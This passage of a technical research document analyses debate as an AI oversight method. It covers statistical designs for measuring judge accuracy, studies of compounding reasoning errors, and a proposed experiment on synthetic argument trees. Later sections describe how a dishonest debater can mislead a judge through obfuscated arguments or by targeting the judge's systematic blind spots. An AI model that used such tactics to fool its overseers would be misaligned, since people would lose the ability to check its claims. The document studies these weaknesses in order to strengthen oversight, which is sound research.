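A regression can combine all of these debates in one analysis. Let p be the chance that judge j gives the correct verdict on question q. A suitable model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α_q + u_j + β₀b + β₁n + β₂T + β₃c + β₄g

The left side is the log-odds of a correct verdict. On the right, α_q describes how easy the question is and u_j how good the judge is. The other variables are:

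- b, the log-odds that the judge gave the correct answer before the debate
- n, the number of rounds
- T, the length of the transcript in thousands of tokens
- c, which is 1 if the honest debater speaks last and 0 otherwise
- g, the honest debater's skill rating minus the dishonest debater's

If β₁ is −0.1, one more round lowers accuracy from 80% to 78.4% when the other terms in the equation stay the same. The skill ratings should come from separate debates of a single length, because using the same verdicts to calculate the ratings and test the model would be circular.

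With only three verdicts per question, estimating a separate α_q for each question wastes data, because questions that judges always get right don't help estimate the effect of length. The usual alternative is a mixed-effects model, which treats the question and judge terms as random draws from a distribution. This could bias the estimate if hard questions got longer debates, but the randomised caps prevent that.

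The model can't separate rounds from tokens if each round adds the same amount of text. Suppose every speech has 200 tokens, so each round adds 400 and T = 0.4n. Then

β₁n + β₂T = (β₁ + 0.4β₂)n

and the debates reveal only the value in brackets. If it is −0.10, at least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | β₁ (per round) | β₂ (per thousand tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Only rounds do harm | −0.10 | 0 |
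| Only text does harm | 0 | −0.25 |
| Rounds help but text does more harm | +0.10 | −0.50 |

All three give the same prediction for every debate, so collecting more debates of this kind can't distinguish them.

Small natural differences in speech length do little to separate the effect of rounds from the effect of tokens. If the correlation between rounds and tokens is 0.98, the standard error of β₁ is about five times as large as it would be with no correlation, and the experimenter needs about 25 times as many debates to get the same precision. These differences may also bias the estimate, since a debater may write more because it is losing.

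The design has to vary the number of rounds and the total length of the text independently. The combination described earlier, with three or six rounds and 900 or 1,800 total words, reduces the correlation between them to zero. β₁ then measures the effect of dividing the same amount of text among more rounds, which includes any harm from shorter speeches. Padding can add text without changing the speeches, but it also has drawbacks.

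Michael and colleagues provide a precedent for part of this analysis. To check that differences between judges didn't explain debate's lead over consultancy, they fitted the model

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β_s + u_j + v_sj

where β_s is the effect of the setting, such as human debate or human consultancy, u_j is the judge's general skill and v_sj is the judge's particular skill in that setting. The estimates imply that a typical judge would be right about 86% of the time in human debates and 75% in human consultancies. Judges did differ a lot. The best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged.

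Their model has no terms for the question, rounds, tokens, closing speaker or debaters' skill. Leaving out the closing speaker probably did little harm to their comparison, because the two sides' answers were randomly assigned. The missing question term matters more for a study of length. Adding the number of rounds to their model wouldn't isolate the effect of length, because the judges chose when to stop.

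### Data from debates that judges ended themselves

Existing data can still be useful if something random influenced the length of the debates. Michael and colleagues penalized judges 0.05 points for each extra round. Suppose they had instead randomly set the penalty at 0.02 or 0.15 points for each debate. Judges with the higher penalty would tend to stop earlier, for a reason unrelated to the question being debated. A variable that shifts length in this way is called an instrument.

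Imagine that debates with the low cost averaged 3.6 rounds and 80% accuracy, while those with the high cost averaged 2.4 rounds and 77.6%. The estimated effect of a round is the difference in accuracy divided by the difference in rounds:

(80 − 77.6)/(3.6 − 2.4) = 2 percentage points

This analysis assumes that the cost affects accuracy only by changing the number of rounds. That assumption fails if judges who face a high cost read more carefully, or if debaters know the cost and present their best quotes sooner. The analysis also assumes that a higher cost never makes a judge continue for longer. Even if both assumptions hold, the estimate applies only to debates whose length depended on the cost. Michael and colleagues' data can't support this analysis because the cost in their experiment never varied.

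Weighting also works without a random cost. The experimenter uses each debate's record to estimate the chance that it would end when it did, then weights the debate by one divided by that chance. In the earlier example, debates on easy questions had a 70% chance of stopping after one round and those on hard questions had a 30% chance, so their weights are 1.43 and 3.33. The 700 easy debates then have a total weight of 1,000, as do the 300 hard ones. Weighted accuracy is 80%, the same as a fixed length would have given. The correction also works for longer debates, but it is less precise. Only 19 easy debates ended after four rounds, and each gets a weight of about 53, so the 122 debates of that length give about as much precision as 64 equally weighted ones.

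The method assumes that the record includes everything that affects both when the judge stops and whether the verdict is right. The example meets this assumption only because the experimenter knows which questions are hard. Michael and colleagues' records include the judge's probability after every round, which should capture much of the difficulty, but a judge might continue because of a suspicion they never wrote down.

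Weighting also requires every kind of debate to have some chance of ending at each length. A judge who follows the scoring rule always stops once their confidence passes 99.4%. If no debates continue past that point, weighting can't show how another round would have changed them.

### How many debates the experiment needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from p₁ to p₂ at the 5% significance level, the number of independent debates needed at each length is

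N = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

An experiment needs about 1,090 debates at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in judge accuracy from 80% to 75% at the 5% significance level. If Michael and colleagues had split their 154 human debates evenly between two fixed lengths, they would have had only about a 12% chance of detecting this fall. They could have reliably detected only a fall of about 20 points or more.

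Pairing by question can reduce the number. If D is the share of questions on which the short and long debates lead to different verdicts, and d is the fall in accuracy, the number of questions needed is

N = 7.85 × (D − d²)/d²

Each question now has two debates, so N is still the number of debates at each length. The table shows how N depends on the correlation between the two verdicts when accuracy falls from 80% to 75%.

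| Correlation between verdicts | Questions with different verdicts | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 1,090 |
| 0.2 | 28% | 870 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 550 |
| 0.8 | 7% | 220 |

Verdicts from repeated debates on the same question may not be strongly correlated. Suppose again that judges are right about 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones, and that longer debates lower both figures by five points. Even with this large difference, pairing reduces the number of questions required only to about 950. In Michael and colleagues' data, verdicts varied about as much within questions as overall, which gives no reason to expect a larger saving.

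Truncation should reduce the number of questions needed by more, because the two transcripts share their early speeches. When *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* removed rebuttals, at most 6% of verdicts changed in the pairings where debate helped. At that rate, about 180 questions would be enough to detect a five-point fall in accuracy. But a fall that large would require nearly all the changes to be from right to wrong, and a weak judge that is sensitive to length would probably change more of its verdicts. If 15% changed, the experiment would need about 460 questions.

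Running more debates on each question does not make up for a lack of pairing. Suppose an experiment uses 218 questions for short debates and a different 218 for long ones, with five debates on each question. Each length then has 1,090 debates, but verdicts on the same question tend to agree. With the difference in difficulty from the last example, the debates at each length would provide only about as much information as 700 independent ones.

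## Synthetic reasoning tasks of known depth

A program that generates questions can fix the number of dependent steps in advance, whereas randomising the number of debate rounds doesn't control depth. Suppose the program asks for a running total of 4, 7, −2 and 9. The correct totals are 4, 11, 9 and 18, and each step is a small addition. To double the depth, the program adds four more numbers of similar size. If a model answers 4, 11, 13 and 22, the experimenter can see that it made a mistake at the third step and then correctly added 9 to a wrong total, which they couldn't learn from a wrong verdict on a story.

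Researchers have mostly used these tasks to study single models. The results are still relevant to debate because they show how errors at one step affect the next.

### Errors planted in a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to the running total. The model didn't need to plan or use outside knowledge, and the hundredth addition was no harder than the first.

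In one test, Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters were told to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. That implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn, so the rate must have risen after the first turn.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how often a model updated its total correctly, whether or not the previous total was right. In the example above, the answer 22 counts as a correct update. This accuracy also fell as the task went on. Two possible reasons were the growing amount of text and what they call self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones.

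To separate the effect of a longer history from the effect of earlier errors, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of these would be wrong, and compared accuracy at turn 100, so that the history was equally long in every version. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, which suggests that length itself lowers their accuracy. Adding errors to the history lowered it further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after a correct history, but they also became less accurate as the share of errors rose.

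Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because training teaches models to produce a likely continuation of the text, and a history full of mistakes makes another mistake likely. But the accuracy of Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on was stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning traces didn't refer back to those answers. If the models were adding up all the numbers afresh at each turn, no turn depended on the one before, and the task lost the depth the experimenters built into it.

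The correct-history condition approximately measures the per-step error rate ε, which was still close to zero at turn 100 for the largest models. Self-conditioning starts only after a first mistake, so it doesn't change the chance of a flawless chain, but it lowers average accuracy per turn as more runs contain a mistake.

In a debate, self-conditioning would matter most for recovery from errors. An honest debater that has defended one false sub-claim may be less likely to notice the error, or more likely to misjudge a claim on another branch. A debater also reads its opponent's false statements. Sinha and colleagues planted errors only in the model's own answers, so their experiment can't show whether an opponent's errors do the same harm.

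Asking models to check their previous total helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks used up its context window. Showing models only the most recent turns kept them accurate for longer. Debaters might benefit in the same way from seeing only the claim currently in dispute, provided they don't need the earlier argument.

Testing the steps separately would not have revealed the problem. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers, but their accuracy fell when they had to do both while keeping a total. Measuring a debater's error rate on isolated sub-claims could likewise underestimate its error rate in a real chain. Sinha and colleagues also counted badly formatted answers as wrong, and put their share at around 0.1 for most models. Formatting is unlikely to explain why planted errors lowered accuracy, since the artificial histories all used the correct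 format.

In a separate test, models received many words at once and had to give only the final total. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a constant error rate explained GPT-5's result, it would be about 0.01% per word, low enough to give 99% accuracy over 64 levels. So even in 2025, compounding would hardly have mattered in a deep debate if every step were as easy as adding a two-digit number, but sub-claims in real arguments are much harder to check.

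### Whether one error causes the next

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern without planting any errors. Models made a mistake on 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step (95% CI 2.8–3.4%) and on 8.9% of steps that followed a mistake (95% CI 8.2–9.6%), a difference too large for chance to explain. These must be new mistakes in updating the state of the puzzle. If inherited errors were also counted, a wrong state would stay wrong and the second figure would be close to 100%.

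The gap could arise because one mistake causes another or because mistakes cluster in harder puzzles. Suppose that a fifth of the puzzles carry a 12% risk of error at every step, the rest carry a 1% risk, and no mistake affects any other. The error rate would then be 3% after a correct step and about 9% after a mistake, because a puzzle with a mistake is more likely to be hard.

Guo and colleagues' puzzles varied in difficulty. In one family, the model rearranges a list of 8, 12 or 16 items by swapping neighbours. A list of eight items never needs more than 28 swaps, so the deepest puzzles, which need up to 60, must have longer lists. Pooling weaker and stronger models would also make errors cluster. The rise in error rate along the chain is too small to explain the gap by itself. Over 60 steps, with the rates Guo and colleagues fitted for GPT-4o, it would produce error rates of 5.0% after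 a correct step and 5.6% after a mistake.

Their figures therefore show that errors cluster, but not why. Sinha and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that errors cause further errors, at least in models that answer without reasoning, because they chose which histories contained mistakes. The same method would work here. An experimenter could take a correct partial solution, swap two items in one of the recorded states, and have the model continue from both versions. The puzzle would be the same in both, so its difficulty couldn't explain any difference between the continuations.

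### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Other features of a task can change with the number of steps, so knowing that number isn't enough. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size, with 25 attempts at each size. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. Accuracy fell to near zero from about eight disks, and a single illegal move failed the whole attempt.

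Shojaee and colleagues took this collapse as evidence of a fundamental limit on reasoning. But each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate per move would also produce a sharp drop in success. At 1% per move with no recovery, success falls from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight and almost zero with ten.

A constant rate can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest twelve-disk solution are the ten-disk solution, so the model failed on moves it could make in the smaller puzzle. Models also used fewer reasoning tokens on the largest puzzles, so the effort per move changed with size. Chance may explain some early failures.

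Critics argued that the models had run out of room to write the answer. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported preliminary tests in which models wrote a short program to solve the fifteen-disk puzzle, with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens. Listing all 32,767 moves would have taken far more than the 64,000 tokens that Shojaee and colleagues allowed. But at roughly ten tokens per move, the eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600, and a complete list would exceed the limit only with thirteen or more disks. With eight disks, the models also made their first mistakes early, typically around move 50 of 255.

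*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to struggle at around eight disks. This counts against output length as the main cause of the early collapse, although there were only ten trials at each size. The result doesn't show that the reasoning itself got harder, because the model still had to make every move correctly to succeed. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without reaching the goal.

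The other main criticism concerned the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river under rules about who may be left together. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs, which made the puzzle unsolvable for six or more pairs. Failures on those puzzles therefore showed nothing about the models. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but the hardest version had five pairs and a three-person boat.

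| Criticism | How well it held up |
|---|---|
| Models ran out of output tokens | Plausible for the largest Hanoi puzzles, but not for the first failures at eight disks |
| Some River Crossing puzzles had no solution | Correct for six or more pairs; it doesn't explain failures with three |
| Number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty | Correct, since Gemini found 100 pairs easier than five with a smaller boat |
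| Models knew how to solve Hanoi but failed to list the moves | Supported by the program test, though that test was preliminary |

Shojaee and colleagues' own results also support the last criticism. When they put the Hanoi algorithm in the prompt, models failed at about the same point as before. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble carrying out the plan, not finding it. For an experiment on depth, the River Crossing result matters more as a warning, because a larger puzzle can be easier if its solution repeats a simple pattern.

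### What to hold constant in a generated task

A generator should also keep the amount of work the same at each step. Mannem and colleagues trained small models on puzzles of sizes one to seven and tested them on sizes eight to ten. The best model solved 81% of the larger block-stacking puzzles but none of the larger River Crossing ones. To check a move in block stacking, the model only has to look at the top of a stack. In River Crossing, it has to check everyone on both banks, so each step gets harder as the puzzle grows.

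Their results also show why generated instances need checking. In a puzzle about swapping coloured checkers, the best models appeared to solve 1.11% of the validation instances, but all of that 1.11% started with the checkers in the goal position and so required no moves.

Debate questions could come from Guo and colleagues' task generators, which include chains of arithmetic, logic circuits and short programs whose variables the model has to track. Logical deductions and questions that link several facts could also work. Each kind of task produces intermediate answers that two debaters could dispute, but each also has shortcuts that reduce its real depth.

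| Task | What sets the depth | What to hold constant | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | Number of additions | Size of the numbers | Adding the numbers in any order |
| Rearranging a list | Minimum number of swaps | Number of items | None obvious, but a model may take a longer route |
| Logic circuit | Number of layers | Types of gate | An input that settles the output alone |
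| Logical deduction | Rules between the fact and the conclusion | Wording and number of irrelevant rules | Only one answer appears in the rules |
| Linked facts | Number of links | Number of candidates at each link | Only one candidate is the right kind of thing |

A logic circuit can have many layers and still rarely pass an early error through to its answer, because some gates allow shortcuts. An AND gate gives "true" only if both inputs are true, so if one input is false, the other makes no difference. The same happens in an OR gate when one input is true. Suppose a chain has six such gates, and each takes the result from below along with a random second input. A wrong value at the bottom reaches the top only if none of the six second inputs determines its gate's output by itself, which happens in one of 64 cases. XOR gates, which give "true" when exactly one input is true, avoid this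 because changing one input always changes the output.

An error in a running total always carries forward, but Sinha and colleagues note that a model could in theory add many numbers in parallel instead of in order. They therefore also tested chains of matrix multiplications, which are generally believed not to allow this shortcut. Without reasoning, models couldn't multiply even two matrices, and reasoning greatly increased the number they could handle. The depth of this task is more certain, but its steps are so hard that a weak model may fail at the first one.

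For logical deduction, suppose the rules are that every lorn is a pab, every pab is a tesk and every tesk is red. Mip is a lorn, and the debaters dispute whether Mip is red or blue. The correct argument has three steps, but a judge can choose red without following them because the rules never mention blue. The generator should include an equally long chain that makes some other creature blue. A question about the birthplace of a captain's teacher can also be answered without working out who the teacher is if the text mentions only one town. Invented names help because a model can't recall the answer from its training data. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that familiarity affected their results, since large River Crossing puzzles are probably rarer on the web than Tower of Hanoi solutions.

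### Debates about invented worlds

An informal experiment from 2026 used invented material in actual debates. The experimenter had a model write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, then generate 106 questions about their politics and history. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the descriptions, debated each question three times, with three rounds per debate. The judge was either the same 70B model or an 8B model. It couldn't read the descriptions, but in some conditions it could ask another model, the oracle, whether the text supported particular claims.

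| Questions allowed | Wrong verdicts, 70B judge | Wrong verdicts, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

A few fact checks made the judges less accurate, even though the debates were the same in every row. The oracle's wrong answers caused some of this drop in accuracy. The 70B judge once asked whether a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The text reported the payment but didn't mention a dispute, so the oracle should have answered that the text didn't address this. Instead, it answered "no". The 8B judge more often checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater too much. With 20 questions, the 70B judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, which is too few debates to rule out an error rate of several percent.

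These results concern how a judge uses evidence, and they can't show whether errors compound. Every debate had three rounds, and the experimenter didn't vary the depth of the arguments. The questions were supposed to combine several facts, but nobody recorded how many or the order in which they depended on one another. The answers also involved some deliberate uncertainty, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened an economy overall. An experimenter could check each fact against the description, but not always the inference from the facts to the answer. The 70B judge's accuracy was already 98% without the oracle, which left little room for debate length or depth to visibly improve it.

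No published experiment on judged debate seems to have varied reasoning depth while recording whether every sub-claim was true. The single-model studies use tasks with known steps but have no opponent or judge. The studies set in invented worlds include both but don't measure depth.

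## A debate experiment on synthetic argument trees

In this proposed design for a judged debate, the experimenter sets the depth and knows whether every sub-claim is true. The design combines hidden evidence, generated tasks, planted errors and random assignment.

### A tree with one false leaf

The program splits a root claim into b sub-claims, called its children, and splits each child again until the tree reaches depth d, where the claims are called leaves. When Alice has to defend a false root, the program makes exactly one leaf false, which makes every claim above it false too. All the other claims are true.

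At each level, Alice presents the children of the disputed claim, both sides comment, and Bob names the child he thinks is false. The debate then moves to that child. The judge checks the leaf that Bob reaches, seeing only that leaf and each side's last comment about it. Bob wins if the leaf is false.

Suppose Alice claims that a wholesaler shipped 511 items in a week. There were three regions with three orders each, so the tree has three children per claim and a depth of two.

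| Claim | Alice's figure | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 511 | 501 |
| North | 158 | 158 |
| Centre | 152 | 152 |
| South | 201 | 191 |
| South, first order (6 boxes of 14) | 94 | 84 |
| South, second order (8 boxes of 9) | 72 | 72 |
| South, third order (7 boxes of 5) | 35 | 35 |

Alice's figures add up at both levels, so Bob can't win by checking her addition. He has to name South and then the first order. The judge works out that 6 × 14 is 84, and Bob wins. If Bob names Centre by mistake, all three orders he can choose from are correct (5 × 13 = 65, 3 × 17 = 51 and 9 × 4 = 36), and the judge will confirm whichever one he picks. If Bob guessed at both levels, he would win one debate in nine.

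The program should make the root true in half of the trees. In these trees, every leaf is true, Alice is the honest debater, and Bob has to challenge a correct claim. Without them, a judge that called every leaf false would look perfect whenever Bob played well.

### Keeping the other conditions equal

Bob's first choice in the example is harder than his second because it covers nine orders instead of three. At depth six it would cover 729, so accuracy would fall with depth partly because the first choices got harder. To prevent this, the program can give both debaters a ledger, hidden from the judge, with one short calculation for every claim. The entry for South might be 13 × 15 − 4. Each choice then takes three calculations of the same kind, whether a child covers one order or 243.

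The same generator should supply the numbers for every level, including the leaves. Current models rarely get small sums wrong, so the experimenter has to run pilot debates with larger and larger numbers until the honest debater errs on about 5% of its choices. At an error rate of 0.01%, six levels would lower accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points, too little for any experiment of practical size to detect.

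Every debate has six rounds. In a tree of depth six, all of them concern the path to the leaf. In a tree of depth two, four rounds are side-disputes, in which Alice presents three unrelated claims and Bob names one, but his choice can't affect the verdict. Shallow and deep debates therefore contain about the same amount of text and the same number of choices for Bob. The program scatters the side-disputes among the other rounds and doesn't reveal who was right in them.

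The side-disputes also show how often Bob errs on an isolated choice in the middle of a transcript of normal length. If he errs on 5% of these isolated choices and 8% of the choices on the path, something about following an argument downwards makes the choices harder.

The false child should come first, second and third equally often, and each side's comments should appear first in half of the debates. The same model plays both sides. It may still be better at defending claims than at finding errors, but the roles are the same at every depth. The judge reads comments about only one leaf, so a persuasive debater can't build up an advantage over successive rounds.

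### Counting first mistakes

In a tree with a false root, Bob goes off course the first time he names a true child. The error rate at level k is

ε_k = first mistakes at level k / debates still correct on reaching level k

Here are some invented results from 1,000 debates of depth six.

| Level | Debates still correct on arrival | First mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
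| 2 | 950 | 48 | 5.1% |
| 3 | 902 | 45 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 857 | 43 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 814 | 41 | 5.0% |
| 6 | 773 | 38 | 4.9% |

Bob reaches the false leaf in the remaining 735 debates. Dividing each count by all 1,000 debates would make the error rate appear to fall from 5.0% to 3.8%, although Bob is equally reliable at every level.

Each of these rates has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points, so a real rise from 5% to 6% could easily go unnoticed. The experimenter can get a more sensitive test by combining the levels, estimating ε from trees of depth two and using it to predict accuracy at depth six. If the prediction is 73.5% and Bob reaches the false leaf only 66% of the time, his choices must get less reliable in deeper trees.

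If Bob finds some trees harder than others, his error rate can still seem to fall with depth because the hard trees drop out first, as in the mixed world described earlier. The experimenter can avoid this by scripting a correct path through the first five levels and having Bob take over at the sixth, so that every tree contributes to the estimate.

The experiment measures how often Bob makes a mistake, whether that rate changes with depth, and how often he notices a mistake in time to correct it. It doesn't test whether compounding is possible, because the structure of the tree guarantees that Bob loses the debate if he leaves a mistake uncorrected.

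### Planting a mistake

Recovery can be measured only if the rules let Bob change his mind. After a wrong choice, all the children he sees are true, so a careful debater should notice that something is wrong. The experimenter can let him reply that none of the children is false, return to any earlier claim and choose again. Each debate also needs a few spare rounds for this, and side-disputes fill any that Bob doesn't use.

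The program then writes two versions of the debate's opening. In one, Bob correctly follows the false claims through the first two levels. In the other, he names a true child at level two. The real debater takes over at level three and is not told which version it has.

Suppose Bob goes back and corrects the planted mistake at level three in 100 of 500 debates, so the recovery rate r at that level is 20%. If r stays at 20% and ε is 5%, the recovery equation predicts 84% accuracy at depth six, compared with 74% without recovery. The debates with a correct opening are needed as a control, because a debater that always went back would have a high recovery rate but would also abandon every correct path. Those needless reversals count towards ε.

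A planted mistake on the path puts Bob on a true branch and also adds his own error to the transcript. To separate these effects, the program can plant wrong choices by Bob in several closed side-disputes. His position on the path then stays the same, so any rise in his later error rate comes from having seen the mistakes. This would test whether the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in running totals also occurs in debate. Planting false statements by Alice in the side-disputes of another group of debates would show whether an opponent's errors do similar harm.

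### Replacing the debaters and the judge

A wrong verdict can come from Bob's path or from the judge's check of the leaf. To separate these sources, the experimenter can replace either one with a program. Scripted debaters always reach the false leaf and make standard comments about it, and a programmed judge always calculates the leaf correctly. Suppose trees of depth six with false roots give these results:

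| | Programmed judge | Real judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted debaters | 100% | 92% |
| Real debaters | 73.5% | To be measured |

If the two kinds of error are independent, the other figures predict the missing one. Bob wins if he reaches the false leaf and the judge recognises it, or if he reaches a true leaf and the judge wrongly rejects it:

0.735 × 0.92 + 0.265 × 0.08 = 0.697

The predicted accuracy is therefore 69.7%. With 1,000 debates in each condition, a gap of up to about four points between the prediction and the result could be due to chance.

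A larger gap means the debaters affect how well the judge checks the leaf. If accuracy is only 62%, for example, Alice may be talking the judge out of correct calculations through her comments. Showing the judge the same leaves with standard comments would test this. If accuracy then rose to about 70%, limiting what the debaters can say to the judge would help more than training Bob to choose better.

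The prediction also assumes that the judge errs on 8% of true leaves, but scripted debaters never reach a true leaf in a tree with a false root. The experimenter has to measure that error rate separately, with scripts that take a wrong turn. If the judge wrongly rejected 30% of true leaves, the prediction would be 75.6%. That is higher than with a perfect judge, because Bob would sometimes reach a true leaf by mistake and still win when the judge rejected it.

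With scripted debaters, the real judge should be equally accurate at every depth, since it always sees one leaf of the same kind. If its accuracy varies with depth, the leaves or comments must differ between shallow and deep trees. The experimenter can also show the judge the whole transcript. If accuracy with scripted debaters then drops from 92% to 80%, the 12-point drop comes from the longer reading, not from bad arguments.

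The real judge also has to be able to do the leaf calculations. Otherwise it would mostly guess, and its results would be weak evidence about debates with a more suitable judge.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Bob can always find the planted flaw by checking the ledger carefully, whereas neither debater can find the flaw in the obfuscated arguments mentioned earlier. Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported this problem in *Debate update* after testing debate with people.

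Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that nobody has factored. Fast tests show that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, choosing X so that a factor seems equally likely on either side. One of the claims must be false, but the honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, because being able to tell reliably which claim is false would let it factor the number.

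A dishonest critic can say the same about a long, correct argument. If the judge checks one step, it will be true in the correct argument and almost certainly true in the flawed one, so the check hardly helps. Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that a judge might learn to distrust the factoring argument because it looks so different from an ordinary proof. They were more worried by their experiments with people debating physics problems, where they found they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

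An AI usually can't write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person could check may be far too long to produce, even if the AI's own calculation is short.

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe from formal logic that an experimenter could use to generate obfuscated trees. Suppose Alice again claims that the wholesaler shipped 511 items, and both debaters know from the ledger that this is false. The program deals a sealed card, A, which is equally likely to be red or black. Alice makes two claims:

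1. Card A is red.
2. If card A is red, the wholesaler shipped 511 items.

The first claim is false if card A is black, and the second is false if it is red. Bob knows that exactly one is false but cannot tell which. If he picks the first claim, Alice introduces card B and says that if B is red then A is red, and that if that conditional is true then A is red. If A is black, exactly one of these new claims is false, and the colour of B determines which. Alice can continue this to any depth, and the judge opens the relevant cards at the end.

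After six levels there are 64 leaves, and Bob has a 1.6% chance of reaching the false one. His measured error rate is 50% per level, even though he reasoned correctly throughout. Reporting ε separately for ledger trees and card trees would show how much of the loss comes from carelessness and how much from flaws that nobody could find. The cards are an extreme case because no amount of computation would reveal them, whereas a stronger debater might find the flaw in an obfuscated physics argument.

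### Probabilities in place of a single choice

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed, Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each sub-claim and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice, the prover, chooses which sub-claim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right about the direction, and loses if she is wrong.

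In the card tree, Bob can give each of the first two claims a 50% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks, he gives each of its children a 25% chance, and by the sixth level the chance is 1/64. The leaf Alice reaches is usually true, and she then gains 1/64 of a point for showing that Bob's doubt was misplaced. If it is false, she loses 63/64 of a point. On average she gains nothing from hiding the flaw. She also gives up the small initial reward she would have earned by agreeing with Bob about the root.

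Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do well against any fixed strategy of Alice's without using much more computation than she does. He needs probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, which is easier than knowing the truth. This holds only when each claim has few children, because the proof's limit on Bob's computation grows more than eightfold with every additional child.

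The protocol can reject correct arguments, though. If a conclusion depends on every one of many sub-claims, Bob can defeat it by expressing a little doubt about each. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if giving each sub-claim a δ chance of being wrong changes the conclusion with probability at most ρδ. This definition comes from their July 2026 revision, which corrected an error in the original. If all b children must be true, ρ equals b, the highest possible value, so the proposed tree with one false leaf is the hardest case for this protocol. With three children and a depth of six, an honest Alice's guaranteed average payoff is 1/2,187 of a point, a very weak training signal.

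A tree can be more stable if its claims need only majority support. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) studies a protocol in which Alice says which sub-claims are true and loses at once if her argument is too sensitive to errors in them. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument. If Alice's original claim is false, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever she does. The table applies this to claims with nine sub-claims each.

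| Rule for the parent claim | Sub-claims Alice says are true | ρ | Minimum chance of catching a false root at depth six |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine must be true | 9 | 9 | 1 in 531,441 |
| At least five must be true | 5 | 5 | 1 in 15,625 |
| At least five must be true | 6 | 3 | 1 in 729 |
| At least five must be true | 9 | 1.8 | 1 in 34 |

In the third row, a false parent has at most four true children, so at least two of the six that Alice vouches for must be false. If Bob picks one of the six at random, he finds a false one at least a third of the time. He doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false, so obfuscation doesn't lower this chance, and repeating the debate raises it.

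This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. Running the proposed experiment with both kinds of parent claim, and with and without sealed cards, would show how much majority support helps real debaters. Majority support can't help with arguments that need every step, such as most mathematical proofs. Li and colleagues prove that a protocol that can learn about human judgement only by asking questions needs on the order of ρ^d questions to find a flaw reliably. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and reserving debate for the rest.

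### Dishonest debaters who look for weak points

The program places the false leaf at random, but a dishonest debater would put it where Bob is most likely to miss it. Suppose Bob errs on 2% of choices involving addition, 2% of those involving multiplication and 11% of those involving percentages. His average error rate is 5%, which gives 73.5% accuracy over six levels. If Alice can make every level about percentages, accuracy falls to 50%.

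The judge's systematic errors can do even more damage. A judge that is 92% accurate may make scattered errors, or it may misjudge every leaf with a negative result and no others. In the second case, Alice can win every debate by making sure the false leaf has a negative result. Carro and colleagues describe earlier work showing that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggesting that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. If three judges have different weaknesses, two could outvote the one that misjudges a given leaf, but three copies of one model would probably all misjudge it.

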